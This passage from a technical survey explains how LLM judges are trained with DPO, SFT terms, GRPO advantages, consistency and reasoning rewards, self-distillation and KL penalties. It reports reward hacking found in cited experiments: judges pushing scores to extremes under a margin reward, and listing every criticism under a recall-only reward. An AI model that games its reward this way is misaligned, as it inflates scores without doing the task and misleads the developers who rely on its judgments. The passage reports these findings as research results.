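The results from *Think-J* suggest that the loss matters as much as the source of the traces. Huang and colleagues also used SFT on the preferred traces from their judge-and-critic data, which lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 76.5 after its warm start to 74.8 with HelpSteer2-Preference and 72.2 with HH-RLHF. DPO on the HelpSteer2-Preference data instead raised the score to 83.2. Traces written for a known verdict can therefore help a judge on unfamiliar data when the judge learns from the contrast between good and bad traces.

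These methods check only the verdict, so a preferred trace can contain bad reasoning. Ye and colleagues give an example in which soldiers build a 2,000-metre line and average 350 metres a day for the first three days. The question is how much they must build on each of the remaining two days. One answer correctly gives 475 metres, and the other gives 700 because of a subtraction error. The trained judge picked 475, but its trace called the 700-metre answer "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the error. In a DPO dataset, this trace would qualify as preferred because its verdict is correct.

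To see whether training reduced such problems, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the judge's reasoning at five points between 2,000 and 50,000 trace pairs. The reasoning became more accurate as training went on, but less consistent with the verdict. They suspect that the judge's ability to choose an answer improved faster than its ability to explain the choice, because the labels supervise only the choice.

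### Plans and executions in EvalPlanner

EvalPlanner, which Saha and colleagues released in January 2025, divides each trace into a plan, its execution and a verdict. A seed model first writes the plan from the user's request alone, which is meant to keep it from tailoring the plan to a preferred answer. It then reads the answers and follows the plan to reach a verdict.

One request in the paper asks for two attributes from a description of a French pub, its name and the type of place. The plan is to check that both attributes are present, compare their values with the text, and look for anything the user did not request. Answer A also lists the location and price range, while answer B gives only the two attributes. In the execution, the judge finds that both answers leave out "French", but picks B because it follows the request more closely.

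Saha and colleagues sample 40 traces for each preference pair, four for each combination of plan and answer order. If three of these four reach the correct verdict, each can be paired with the incorrect one, giving three trace pairs. After the warm start, they apply DPO, then repeat it once on new preference pairs with traces from the updated judge.

DPO can teach the judge that one plan is better than another only if the paired traces have different plans. When two traces start with the same plan, the probability of that plan is the same in both and cancels out of the margin, so DPO trains only the execution and the verdict. Saha and colleagues describe their data as varying in both plans and executions, but in their formula for the dataset, the two traces in a pair share the same plan.

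The form of the plan affects performance even before DPO. After its warm start, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 86.8 on RewardBench when its plans could take any form, 84.8 when they had to be lists of verification questions, and 83.9 when they had to be lists of criteria. The untrained model scored 84.0. A fixed list may suit some requests poorly, since a mathematics problem needs a worked solution and a coding problem needs test cases.

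The gains from the complete method varied by model and benchmark. It raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 69.5 to 82.1 on RM-Bench and from 48.6 to 56.6 on JudgeBench, both measured by position-consistent accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct improved by a similar amount on RM-Bench, from 64.9 to 80.0, but hardly changed on JudgeBench, from 50.3 to 50.9. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the size of any gain on it is uncertain.

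### Training on several kinds of judgment

A judge may also need to rate a single answer or classify it as acceptable or unacceptable. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, trained judges for these tasks as well as pairwise comparison. They used 680,000 training examples, many more than the other groups. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, they combined DPO with an SFT term and used three types of trace pair:

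- Critique pairs contrast written reasoning and its verdict with a worse example of the same.
- Judgment pairs concentrate on the verdict, which would otherwise be a few tokens at the end of a long critique.
- Response deduction pairs reverse the task, so that the model works back from a judgment to the answer it describes.

Response deduction gives the model practice in connecting a critique with the features of an answer. This could discourage generic praise or criticism, which contains little information about the particular answer.

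Wang, Xu and colleagues tested their judges on 13 benchmarks: seven for pairwise comparison, four for single ratings and two for classification. The judges had the best aggregate performance among the models compared, and even the 8B judge beat GPT-4o on the pairwise benchmarks. In the November 2025 version of the paper, they add that the judges are a good starting point for further fine-tuning.

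A dataset this large does not seem necessary for pairwise judging. The 70B judge trained by Wang, Xu and colleagues scored 92.7 on RewardBench, while EvalPlanner scored 93.9 with about 22,000 preference pairs. The difference in data is smaller than it appears, because 40 traces for each pair come to about 880,000 traces. EvalPlanner needed fewer labelled answers, but generating its training data still took a lot of computation.

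### Why developers add an SFT term

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can improve while the preferred trace becomes less likely. In the worked example, the log-probability of the preferred trace rose by 2 nats and that of the rejected trace fell by 3. If they had instead fallen by 1 nat and 6 nats, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.47, but the judge would be only 37% as likely as the reference model to write the preferred trace.

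This can happen because correct and incorrect traces share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other. The lost probability goes to traces outside the dataset, which DPO does not evaluate. Some of them may be worse than either trace in the pair or lack a usable verdict.

An SFT term counters this by rewarding the judge for making the preferred trace more likely. Huang and colleagues use the following loss:

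$$L = L_{DPO} - \ln\pi(y_w|x)$$

The second term is 3 nats higher when the preferred trace's log-probability falls by 1 nat than when it rises by 2, so the two cases no longer have the same loss.

Removing the SFT term lowered the RewardBench score of Llama-3-8B from 83.2 to 81.2 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 83.3 to 82.5. Some categories changed more than the overall scores. Llama lost 9.5 points on harder chat and improved slightly in the other three categories. Qwen lost 5.9 points on reasoning but gained 2.5 on safety. The SFT term appears to help, particularly for Llama, but Qwen's 0.8-point drop is smaller than the standard error of the difference.

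The weight of the SFT term varies widely between papers. With a DPO beta of 0.1, the DPO loss initially changes by 0.05 for each nat of change in the log-probability of the preferred trace. The SFT term in the formula above changes by 1, so it is 20 times as strong. If a training program instead averages the SFT term over the tokens of a 500-token trace, the term changes by only 0.002 per nat, and the DPO loss is 25 times as strong. Developers who copy a weight from a paper should therefore check whether their program sums or averages the term.

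Ye and colleagues include an SFT term to reduce over-optimisation, with a weight of 0.000001. A term that small can have had little effect, yet Con-J improved greatly over its starting model. This suggests that DPO can train a good judge with almost no help from SFT, at least with some data and settings. Tracking the log-probability of the preferred traces on held-out data would show whether a particular run needs the SFT term.

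### Reading a reward from a DPO-trained model

DPO can also produce a scalar reward model without training a judge at all. Developers first train an ordinary chat model with DPO on better and worse answers. As *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) explains, the trained model then assigns an implicit reward to any answer *y*:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

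Suppose the trained model gives answer A a log-probability of −40, and the reference model gives it −44. With a DPO beta of 0.1, A's implicit reward is 0.4. For answer B, the log-probabilities are −35 and −36, so its implicit reward is 0.1. The trained model is more likely to write B, but A has the higher reward because training raised A's log-probability more.

This method requires both models to process each answer, but neither has to generate text. It also omits the β ln *Z(x)* term from the derivation. That term is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it does not affect which answer ranks higher. It can differ between prompts, so a reward of 0.4 on one prompt does not necessarily indicate a better answer than 0.1 on another.

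Mahan and colleagues cite results showing that, by 2024, implicit reward models trained with DPO were competitive with conventional scalar reward models on RewardBench, a standard test. However, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reported that they generalised weakly to data unlike their training set, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes poorer generalisation as a trade-off for DPO's simpler training. A possible reason is that the log-ratio adds up changes in the probability of individual tokens, so it may respond to familiar wording as well as to quality.

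These findings do not directly apply to judges trained with DPO on traces. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much training changed the answer's probability, while a generative judge reasons about the answer before giving a verdict. The UltraInteract results are more relevant to generative judges. There, STaR-DPO generalised to new reasoning problems much better than the scalar reward model did.

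## Online training with rule-based rewards

GRPO, the usual method for online training, comes from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 project on mathematical reasoning. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict rewards. *Part I* (2025) explains that GRPO drops this model and instead compares each text with others written for the same prompt.

### From verdicts to advantages

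For each preference pair in a batch, the current judge writes a group of *G* traces. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the traces can reach different verdicts. Trace *i* earns a rule-based reward *R_i* of 1 or 0. The trace's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes this as:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \sigma_R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}$$

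In the sorting problem from the introduction, suppose that six of eight traces pick the correct bare list and two pick the tidy but incorrect sentence. Then:

- the mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75
- the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433
- each correct trace has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58
- each wrong trace has an advantage of (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73

Training makes the six correct traces more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. Programs that divide by *G* − 1 rather than *G* when they compute the standard deviation get advantages of +0.54 for the correct traces and −1.62 for the wrong ones.

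The advantages depend only on the share of correct verdicts, *p*. A correct trace gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)):

| Correct verdicts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight verdicts are correct or all are wrong, the standard deviation is zero. Programs add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), so every advantage is zero. A good judge often gets all eight verdicts right, which is also why sampling from it yields few trace pairs for DPO. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) handles such groups by collecting only samples with nonzero advantages and updating the model once there are enough to fill a batch.

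The rarer outcome in a group always gets the larger advantage in magnitude. This is useful if the judge reaches the right verdict only once in eight attempts, but harmful if the label is wrong. A good judge might contradict a wrong label in seven traces out of eight, and the one trace that agrees with the label would then get an advantage of +2.65.

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. One proposed solution is to skip the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the variant that Hong and colleagues used to train judges with verdict rewards. A single correct attempt among eight then has an advantage of +0.88 instead of +2.65. The drawback is that prompts with only a few correct attempts have less influence, although they may be especially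 valuable for learning.

### The clipped update

GRPO applies a trace's advantage to every token in it. For token *t* of trace *i*, let *r* be the token's probability under the judge in training divided by its probability under the version of the judge that wrote the trace. GRPO maximises the average of the following term, minus a KL penalty:

$$\min\big(r_{i,t}\,A_i,\;\; \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

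The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. If ε is 0.2, the term for a token in a correct trace with an advantage of +0.58 grows until the ratio reaches 1.2 and then stays at about 0.7, which removes the incentive to raise the token's probability further. For a token in a wrong trace, the incentive to lower the probability ends when the ratio reaches 0.8. If an update moves a token's probability in the wrong direction, clipping does not apply, and later updates can correct it. All ratios are 1 at the first update on a new set of traces, so clipping matters only when the program makes several updates from the same set.

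Implementations also differ in how they average over tokens. The original method averages within each trace first, which gives every trace the same weight. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries now average over all the tokens in the group. A wrong trace of 900 tokens then has three times the weight of a correct trace of 300.

Huang and colleagues' published formula uses one ratio for the whole trace. This ratio is very sensitive to small changes in token probabilities, because raising the probability of each of 500 tokens by 0.1% multiplies the probability of the trace by 1.65. They trained with verl, one of the libraries that *PrAg-PO* lists, so their code probably computed a separate ratio for each token.

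### Lucky guesses

A judge that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time. Suppose four traces in a group of eight contain sound reasoning and pick the better answer, while the other four pick at random. On average, two of the guesses are right, which makes six correct verdicts. All six get +0.58, so a third of the rewarded traces contain worthless reasoning.

The two unlucky guesses get −1.73 each, so the average advantage of the four guesses is still negative, at −0.58. The reward therefore favours sound reasoning in the long run, but with a lot of noise. If the pair is so hard that all eight traces are guesses, the verdicts will still differ in 99% of groups, and each of those groups will change the judge based on chance.

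The problem is smaller in mathematics, where a wrong method rarely produces the right number. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check models' reasoning against reference solutions for mathematics problems and against human explanations for preference pairs. They found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare in mathematics. For preference pairs, they found flawed reasoning behind 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a 7B version of RM-R1, a judge trained with online reinforcement learning.

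In one example, the question is about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge prefers the right answer because of its structure and calls both answers factually correct. The human annotator preferred it because the other answer contains historical errors. The percentages may overstate the problem, since a judge can have a good reason that the annotator did not mention.

### Requiring the right verdict in both orders

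Whitehouse and colleagues tried a consistency reward, which gives the judge 1 only if it picks the better answer in both orders of presentation. A judge that guesses at random then earns the reward a quarter of the time instead of half.

This rule also penalises position bias. Suppose a judge cannot tell which answer is better and picks the first one with probability *b*. Under the ordinary reward, it is right with probability *b* in one order and 1 − *b* in the other, which averages 0.5 for any *b*. Under the consistency reward, it succeeds with probability *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 when *b* is 0.5 but only 0.09 when *b* is 0.9.

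The consistency reward made the 8B judge's verdicts more consistent in tests, but it can't detect a bias that is unrelated to position. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders, and it receives the full reward whenever the longer answer is better.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang, Wang and colleagues add a reward for the reasoning itself, using human explanations from the HelpSteer3 dataset. GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from the explanation and from the judge's trace, then calculates their F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's arguments that the annotator also made, with recall, the share of the annotator's arguments that the judge made. The rewards are:

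- −1 for an invalid format
- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a correct verdict with an F1 score of 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ for a correct verdict with a higher F1 score, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1

In the group with four sound traces and four guesses, suppose λ is 0.5 and only the sound traces match the annotator's arguments. The sound traces receive 1.5, the two lucky guesses 1 and the two unlucky guesses 0. The mean is 1, so the advantages are +0.82, 0 and −1.63, and training no longer reinforces the lucky guesses.

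A judge gets no reward for its arguments when its verdict is wrong because, in the researchers' tests, wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed reasoning. Using recall alone tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. This is probably because recall does not penalise a judge for listing every criticism it can think of.

The researchers also tried asking a language model directly whether the judge's reasoning was sound. On 49 labelled examples, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly and 86% of the time when it compared the main arguments with a human explanation. They then trained two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. From about the 70th training step, both models did better on held-out pairs with the combined reward than with the verdict reward alone.

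Few datasets include human explanations, so Wang, Wang and colleagues also train a scalar reward model, MetaRM. It learns to predict the combined reward from the pairs with explanations, then supplies rewards for the other pairs. They keep updating it as the judge's traces change. The resulting judges performed about as well as those trained with a human explanation for every pair. However, the judge could learn to exploit errors in MetaRM's predictions.

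*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) aims to align the judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. One of its prompts turns an evaluation summary into specific points with evidence and discards vague remarks such as "overall poor". Its 30B judge scored 87.1 on RM-Bench, compared with 85.8 for a judge of the same size that Hong and colleagues trained with verdict rewards. The two judges differ in more than their rewards, so the gap does not isolate the effect of supervising the reasoning.

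### Position-selective self-distillation

Hong and colleagues replace the verdict reward with a signal for individual tokens. They use the annotators' short explanations in HelpSteer3-Preference. The same model acts as both student and teacher:

1. The student, which is the judge in training, writes a trace without seeing the explanation.
2. The teacher sees the explanation and calculates its own probabilities for the next token at each position in the student's trace.
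3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If *s_t* is all the text before position *t* and *z* is the explanation, the loss at that position is:

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)$$

Training uses the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets and slowly moves the teacher's weights toward the student's to keep the process stable. The finished judge works without explanations.

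This method can correct the judge when it chooses its criteria. In an analysis of 102 traces, the passages that name and define criteria contained 17% of the tokens but accounted for 44% of the total divergence.

The explanation can make the teacher either more or less certain than the student. In one example, the explanation contains the phrase "correctly includes" about an answer, and the teacher assigns 97% probability to "Correctness" as the next criterion, while no criterion is clearly most probable for the student. In another, a story-writing task, the student assigns 83% to "Originality", but the explanation mentions "factually verifiable" details and the teacher spreads its probability over alternatives including "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

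Hong and colleagues measure this change with entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. They subtract the teacher's entropy from the student's. With only two possible words, a student at 50/50 has an entropy of 0.69 and a teacher at 97/3 has 0.13, so the shift is +0.56. A student at 83/17 and a teacher at 50/50 give a shift of −0.24.

They interpret large positive shifts as encouraging the judge to memorise one way of naming a criterion. They therefore drop the 70% of positions in each trace with the highest shifts and train on the remaining 30%. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct were:

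| Method | RM-Bench chat | RewardBench 2 factuality | RewardBench 2 mathematics | Average of both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reward (Dr. GRPO) | 74.1 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 80.3 |
| Self-distillation, all positions | 76.7 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 80.2 |
| Self-distillation, selected positions | 80.5 | 79.2 | 84.2 | 82.5 |

Self-distillation on all positions improved chat and factuality but lowered the mathematics score, so its average was almost the same as with verdict rewards. Training only on selected positions raised the average by 2.3 points. Keeping a random 30% of positions gave an average of only 79.6, so training on fewer tokens does not by itself explain the gain.

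The selected positions also helped the judge choose the best of eight pieces of creative writing. Its choices beat reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 56% for the judge trained with verdict rewards. Claude Sonnet 5 decided these comparisons, so the result depends partly on that model's preferences.

Self-distillation used explanations that the verdict reward did not, and its learning rate was five times as high. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for the whole recipe than for the token-level loss. The quality of the explanations also matters. A 4B judge averaged 79.0 with human explanations but 77.7 with evaluation criteria written by Claude Opus 4.8, which were nearly eight times as long. Hong and colleagues have not yet extended the method to models that reason at length before answering.

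### Negative rewards and format rewards

Developers who keep the verdict reward often add other terms to it. Whitehouse and colleagues tested a negative reward for wrong verdicts and a format reward for placing the reasoning between the required tags. Besides the benchmarks from the introduction, they used FollowBenchEval, which has 205 pairs and tests whether a judge notices broken constraints, such as a word limit. Their 8B pairwise judge scored:

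| Reward | PPE, human votes | PPE, checkable | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct verdict | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 |
| With negative reward | 60.0 | 59.1 | 85.4 | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 |
| With format reward | 60.2 | 58.3 | 85.6 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 49.3 |

Neither addition gave a clear gain. For the negative reward, this follows from the GRPO formula. If wrong verdicts receive −1 instead of 0 in the group with six correct verdicts, the mean falls to 0.5 and the standard deviation doubles to 0.866, but the advantages are still (1 − 0.5)/0.866 = +0.58 and (−1 − 0.5)/0.866 = −1.73.

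The two reward schemes can therefore differ only if some traces receive a third value, for example because they have no readable verdict. If such traces were rare, the differences between the first two rows are mostly due to chance, including the 2.6 points on RM-Bench and the 6.3 on FollowBenchEval. The format reward changed no score by more than 1.7 points, which is well within that range.

Huang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

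$$R = R_{accuracy} + w_f R_{format} + w_s R_{strength}$$

The accuracy term is the usual verdict reward. The format term is 0 if the format is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. The strength term concerns how much better the judge considers its preferred answer, on a scale from 1 to 3. The paper writes the two weights as β and γ, but this β is neither the DPO beta nor the KL loss coefficient. The RewardBench scores were:

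| Reward setting | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Format weight 1 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| Format weight 0.5 | 90.3 | 84.3 |
| Format weight 0 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| Strength weight 0 | 89.5 | 85.3 |
| Strength weight 0.2 | 90.5 | 84.5 |
| Strength weight 0.5 | 74.8 | 78.3 |

The 32B judge scored 86.5 before training and seven points lower after training without a format reward. Most of the drop was in the reasoning category, where its score fell from 92.0 to 67.3.

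These figures come from the AAAI-26 version of the paper. In the preprint by Huang and colleagues, the smaller model is Llama-3-8B, whose score fell from 84.1 to 80.3 without the format reward. Two other Llama rows in that table exactly repeat scores from different experiments, so the Qwen2.5-7B results are safer to use.

The difference between J1 and Think-J may depend on how often each judge would break the format without a penalty. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey, describes format rewards as a way to make the reasoning and final answer easy to extract and check. J1's verdict reward already serves part of this purpose, because a program cannot match an unreadable verdict with the label. J1 requires only a letter after the reasoning, whereas Think-J requires a verdict and a strength, which gives the judge more chances to make a formatting error.

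The format penalty also changes the judge's incentives when it is unsure. Without the penalty, a wrong verdict and a malformed one, such as "Neither is better", both earn 0. With it, the malformed verdict earns −0.5, so the judge does better by choosing an answer. A verdict reward alone also does not stop the judge from skipping its reasoning. Skipping it would do the most harm on mathematics and code, which could explain the large fall in the reasoning category. Counting the malformed and missing traces in each run would test this explanation.

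The way GRPO scales rewards may explain why halving the format weight had little effect. Suppose all eight verdicts in a group are correct but one trace has the wrong format. With a weight of 1, that trace receives 0.5 and the others receive 1, which gives advantages of −2.65 and +0.38. With a weight of 0.5, the trace receives 0.75, but the advantages are the same, as they would be for any weight above zero.

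Developers can decide whether they need a format reward by tracking the share of traces that contain both reasoning and a readable verdict. If nearly all do, the reward will rarely affect training. If the share starts to fall, even a small penalty for traces missing either one should help.

### Preference strength and score margins

In the Think-J experiments, a strength of 0.2 raised the 32B judge's score by 1.0 point and lowered the 7B judge's by 0.8. Both differences are close to the standard error. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger model can learn how strength relates to its judgment, while the extra task confuses the smaller one.

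That does not explain why both models did so badly at a weight of 0.5. The size of the term may be the reason. If the reward subtracts the error in the strength estimate, the largest possible error of 2 lowers the reward by a full point at this weight. A correct verdict with the worst strength estimate then gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong verdict with a perfect estimate.

The printed formula has the opposite sign, so it rewards larger errors more. This looks like a misprint, and developers who copy the formula should make the term negative. If the training code used the same sign, then at a weight of 0.5 a wrong verdict with the largest error would earn as much as a correct verdict with a perfect estimate. That could also explain the poor result.

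Huang and colleagues also tried a margin-based reward modelled on JudgeLRM, a reasoning judge from 2025. The judge scored each answer, and the reward depended on the gap between the two scores and on whether the verdict was correct. The sign in this formula also appears to be reversed, because the printed version penalises a wide gap when the verdict is correct. The reported behaviour fits a reward that adds the gap for a correct verdict and subtracts it for a wrong one.

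With that reward, a judge that is right with probability *p* and leaves a gap of *m* points can expect:

$$p\,m - (1-p)\,m = (2p-1)\,m$$

A judge with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 2 points with a gap of 10 and 20 points with a gap of 100. The widest gap is therefore best whenever the judge is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiments, the scores did go to extremes such as 0 and 100. Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.0 on RewardBench with the margin reward and 85.3 without it.

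Huang and colleagues tried several versions of the margin reward but could not stop this reward hacking. They think a solution would require preference data with an absolute score for each answer. The problem also led them to score preference strength from 1 to 3, which leaves less room for extreme scores.

### Training a pointwise judge from pairwise labels

Whitehouse and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding only the order of the scores. One version of their 8B pairwise judge wrote a score for each answer and received a reward of 1 if the better answer had the higher score. The size of the gap did not affect the reward, so extreme scores brought no extra reward. This version scored 85.8 on RewardBench, compared with 85.7 for the version that wrote only a verdict.

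The same rule makes it possible to train a pointwise judge without labelled scores. The training program splits each preference pair into two prompts, each with the user's request and one answer. The judge scores each answer separately, and the program compares the two scores.

In this setup, the reward for one trace depends partly on another. Suppose the judge gives the better answer a reasonable 7.0 but gives the worse one 8.5, which is far too high. The order is wrong, so both traces receive a reward of 0, including the one with the reasonable score. Across many samples, accurate scores are still rewarded more often, but the reward is noisier than it would be if each answer had a known correct score to compare against.

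The rule also does not fix the scale of the scores. Scores of 2 and 3 earn the same reward as scores of 2 and 10, so training does not teach the judge what a 7 should mean. A developer who needs an absolute threshold, such as a minimum score of 6 for accepting an answer, would have to check it against separate labels.

The method nevertheless produced large gains. On JudgeBench, the 8B pointwise judge ranked the better answer higher in 57.7% of pairs, up from 46.3% before training. On the checkable half of PPE, it improved from 42.9% to 53.8%. Its traces were 300 to 400 tokens long, compared with about 500 for the pairwise judges, because it had no second answer to discuss.

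Averaging 32 scores for each answer reduced ties and raised overall PPE accuracy from 54.5 to 60.4 for the 8B judge and from 57.8 to 70.0 for the 70B judge. Developers who use a pointwise judge should therefore allow for the compute needed to evaluate each answer several times.

### How DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and JudgeLRM compare

DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and JudgeLRM appeared in April and May 2025, around the same time as J1. All three use reinforcement learning to train judges that reason. JudgeLRM inspired the margin reward in Think-J. Hong and colleagues list RM-R1 among the judges trained with a verdict-match reward.

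A judge's performance can depend heavily on factors other than the reward. In tests by Hong and colleagues, the 7B version of RM-R1 scored 75.0 on RM-Bench and 46.4 on RewardBench 2. Their own 4B judge, trained from Qwen3 with a verdict reward, scored 81.9 and 70.4. The newer judge is smaller, so its higher scores probably come from its starting model, training data or other settings.

DeepSeek-GRM was trained on much more data than J1. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, its developers fine-tuned a 27B model on 1.27 million judging examples before reinforcement learning on 237,000 more. It scored 86.0 on RewardBench with a single evaluation and 90.4 with 32 evaluations combined using a second reward model. The 8B version of J1, trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs, scored 85.7 with one evaluation. DeepSeek-GRM also scored higher on PPE (62.2 against 59.8), but the small gaps suggest that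 its additional data brought limited gains on these benchmarks.

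## Setting the KL coefficient

Huang and colleagues trained their offline judges with a DPO beta of 0.1 and their online judges with a KL loss coefficient of 0.001. Both constants limit how far the judge moves from its reference model, but they multiply different quantities. Their values therefore can't be compared directly, and a good value for one is little help in choosing the other.

### Why 0.1 offline and 0.001 online are not comparable

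DPO beta multiplies the log-ratios of whole traces inside the loss. In the earlier worked example, training had raised the preferred trace by 2 nats and lowered the rejected one by 3, which is a log-ratio margin of 5 nats. The strength with which the loss keeps pushing the two traces apart is β(1 − σ(β × log-ratio margin)):

| Log-ratio margin | DPO beta 0.1 | DPO beta 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.050 | 0.500 |
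| 5 nats | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| 10 nats | 0.027 | 0.00005 |

With a beta of 1, the push starts ten times as strong but has almost gone by 5 nats. The push is equally strong at both settings at about 3.1 nats, and beyond that it is stronger with the lower beta. This is why a higher DPO beta keeps the judge closer to the reference model. The difference in starting strength matters less than it seems, because common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the overall size of the gradient.

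The starting strength does matter when the loss includes an SFT term. In the loss that Huang and colleagues used, the SFT term starts 20 times as strong as the DPO term with a beta of 0.1, but would start only twice as strong with a beta of 1. Raising beta therefore also shifts the balance from the SFT term towards the DPO term. To test beta alone, developers can multiply the SFT weight by the same factor.

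A DPO beta of 0.1 worked for Huang and colleagues, but they do not report a sweep, so it may not be the best value.

In online training, the KL loss coefficient weights a separate penalty against rewards that GRPO has already rescaled. In a group with six correct verdicts out of eight, the standard deviation is 0.433, and dividing by it widens the gap between a right and a wrong verdict from 1 to 2.31. A coefficient of 0.001 is then equivalent to 0.00043 with the raw rewards. If all eight verdicts are correct, the advantages are zero and only the penalty remains, so the update from that group moves the judge back towards the reference model.

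Programs also tend to average the penalty over tokens. A divergence of 5 nats over a 500-token trace then appears in the training log as 0.01. If the program averages the reward term too, the trace length cancels out and the coefficient still weighs the divergence of the whole trace against its advantage. If it averages only the penalty, the penalty becomes 500 times weaker. Developers should check which terms each library averages before copying a coefficient from one to another.

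The KL coefficient in online training and the β in DPO are easy to confuse because DPO is derived from the same objective as online training, with β in the same place. But online training has a fixed reward of 1 or 0, so at the optimum of that objective the log-ratio margin between a correct trace and a wrong one is 1/β, which is 10 nats when β is 0.1 and 1,000 nats when it is 0.001. DPO has no finite target margin when the correct trace always wins. With a β of 0.1, the weight on its gradient at a margin of 10 nats is still more than half its initial value.

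### What the penalty can restrain in online training

The same optimum shows how much accuracy the penalty costs. If the judge starts with accuracy *a* on a preference pair and receives 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the accuracy that maximises reward minus penalty is:

$$a^* = \frac{a\,e^{1/\beta}}{a\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-a)}$$

For a starting accuracy of 60%, this gives 80% with a coefficient of 1 and above 99.9% with a coefficient of 0.1. A pair that the judge gets right only 1% of the time would still reach 99.6% with a coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 0.01 or 0.001, accuracy is practically 100% from either starting point.

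The penalty has so little effect because a perfect judge can stay close to its reference model. If 60% of the reference model's traces are correct, a perfect judge can write only those traces. Each correct trace becomes 1/0.6 times as likely, so the divergence is −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. The penalty is then about 0.05 with a coefficient of 0.1, and about 0.0005 with a coefficient of 0.001, compared with a gain of 0.4 in average reward.

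This calculation assumes raw rewards, a penalty on the divergence of whole traces, and training that follows the exact gradient of the objective. It also assumes that the judge can change its behaviour on one pair without affecting the others, which a neural network can't do. The result therefore shows what the penalty permits on a training pair, not how accurate the judge will be on new pairs.

Small coefficients have more influence on the reasoning. Suppose training changes the wording of a 500-token trace by 0.04 nats per token, or 20 nats in total, without making the verdict more accurate. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.2, a fifth of the reward for a correct verdict. With 0.001, it is 0.02. Developers use KL penalties to reduce drift in the model's language, over-optimisation of the reward, and the loss of earlier abilities (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *A Comedy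 of Estimators*). These problems can all occur without showing in the training accuracy.

### Tests with and without a penalty

Whitehouse and colleagues tried KL coefficients of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0 for their 8B judge and chose 0.01 for its accuracy on a development set. For the 70B judge, they set the coefficient to 0 to encourage it to explore more varied traces. They report the 8B judge's benchmark scores for 0.01 and 0, but not for 0.1 or 0.001.

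The next table compares these scores. The standard errors are calculated as if the two judges' results were independent. The last column is for a run with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over more tokens.

| Benchmark | With penalty | Without penalty | Difference | Standard error of difference | With entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 60.3 | 59.8 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 59.3 |
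| PPE, checkable | 59.2 | 59.4 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 58.9 |
| RewardBench | 85.7 | 84.9 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 84.1 |
| JudgeBench | 42.0 | 42.9 | +0.9 | 3.7 | 39.4 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | 69.8 | −3.6 | 1.0 | 71.7 |
| FollowBenchEval | 48.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 42.4 |

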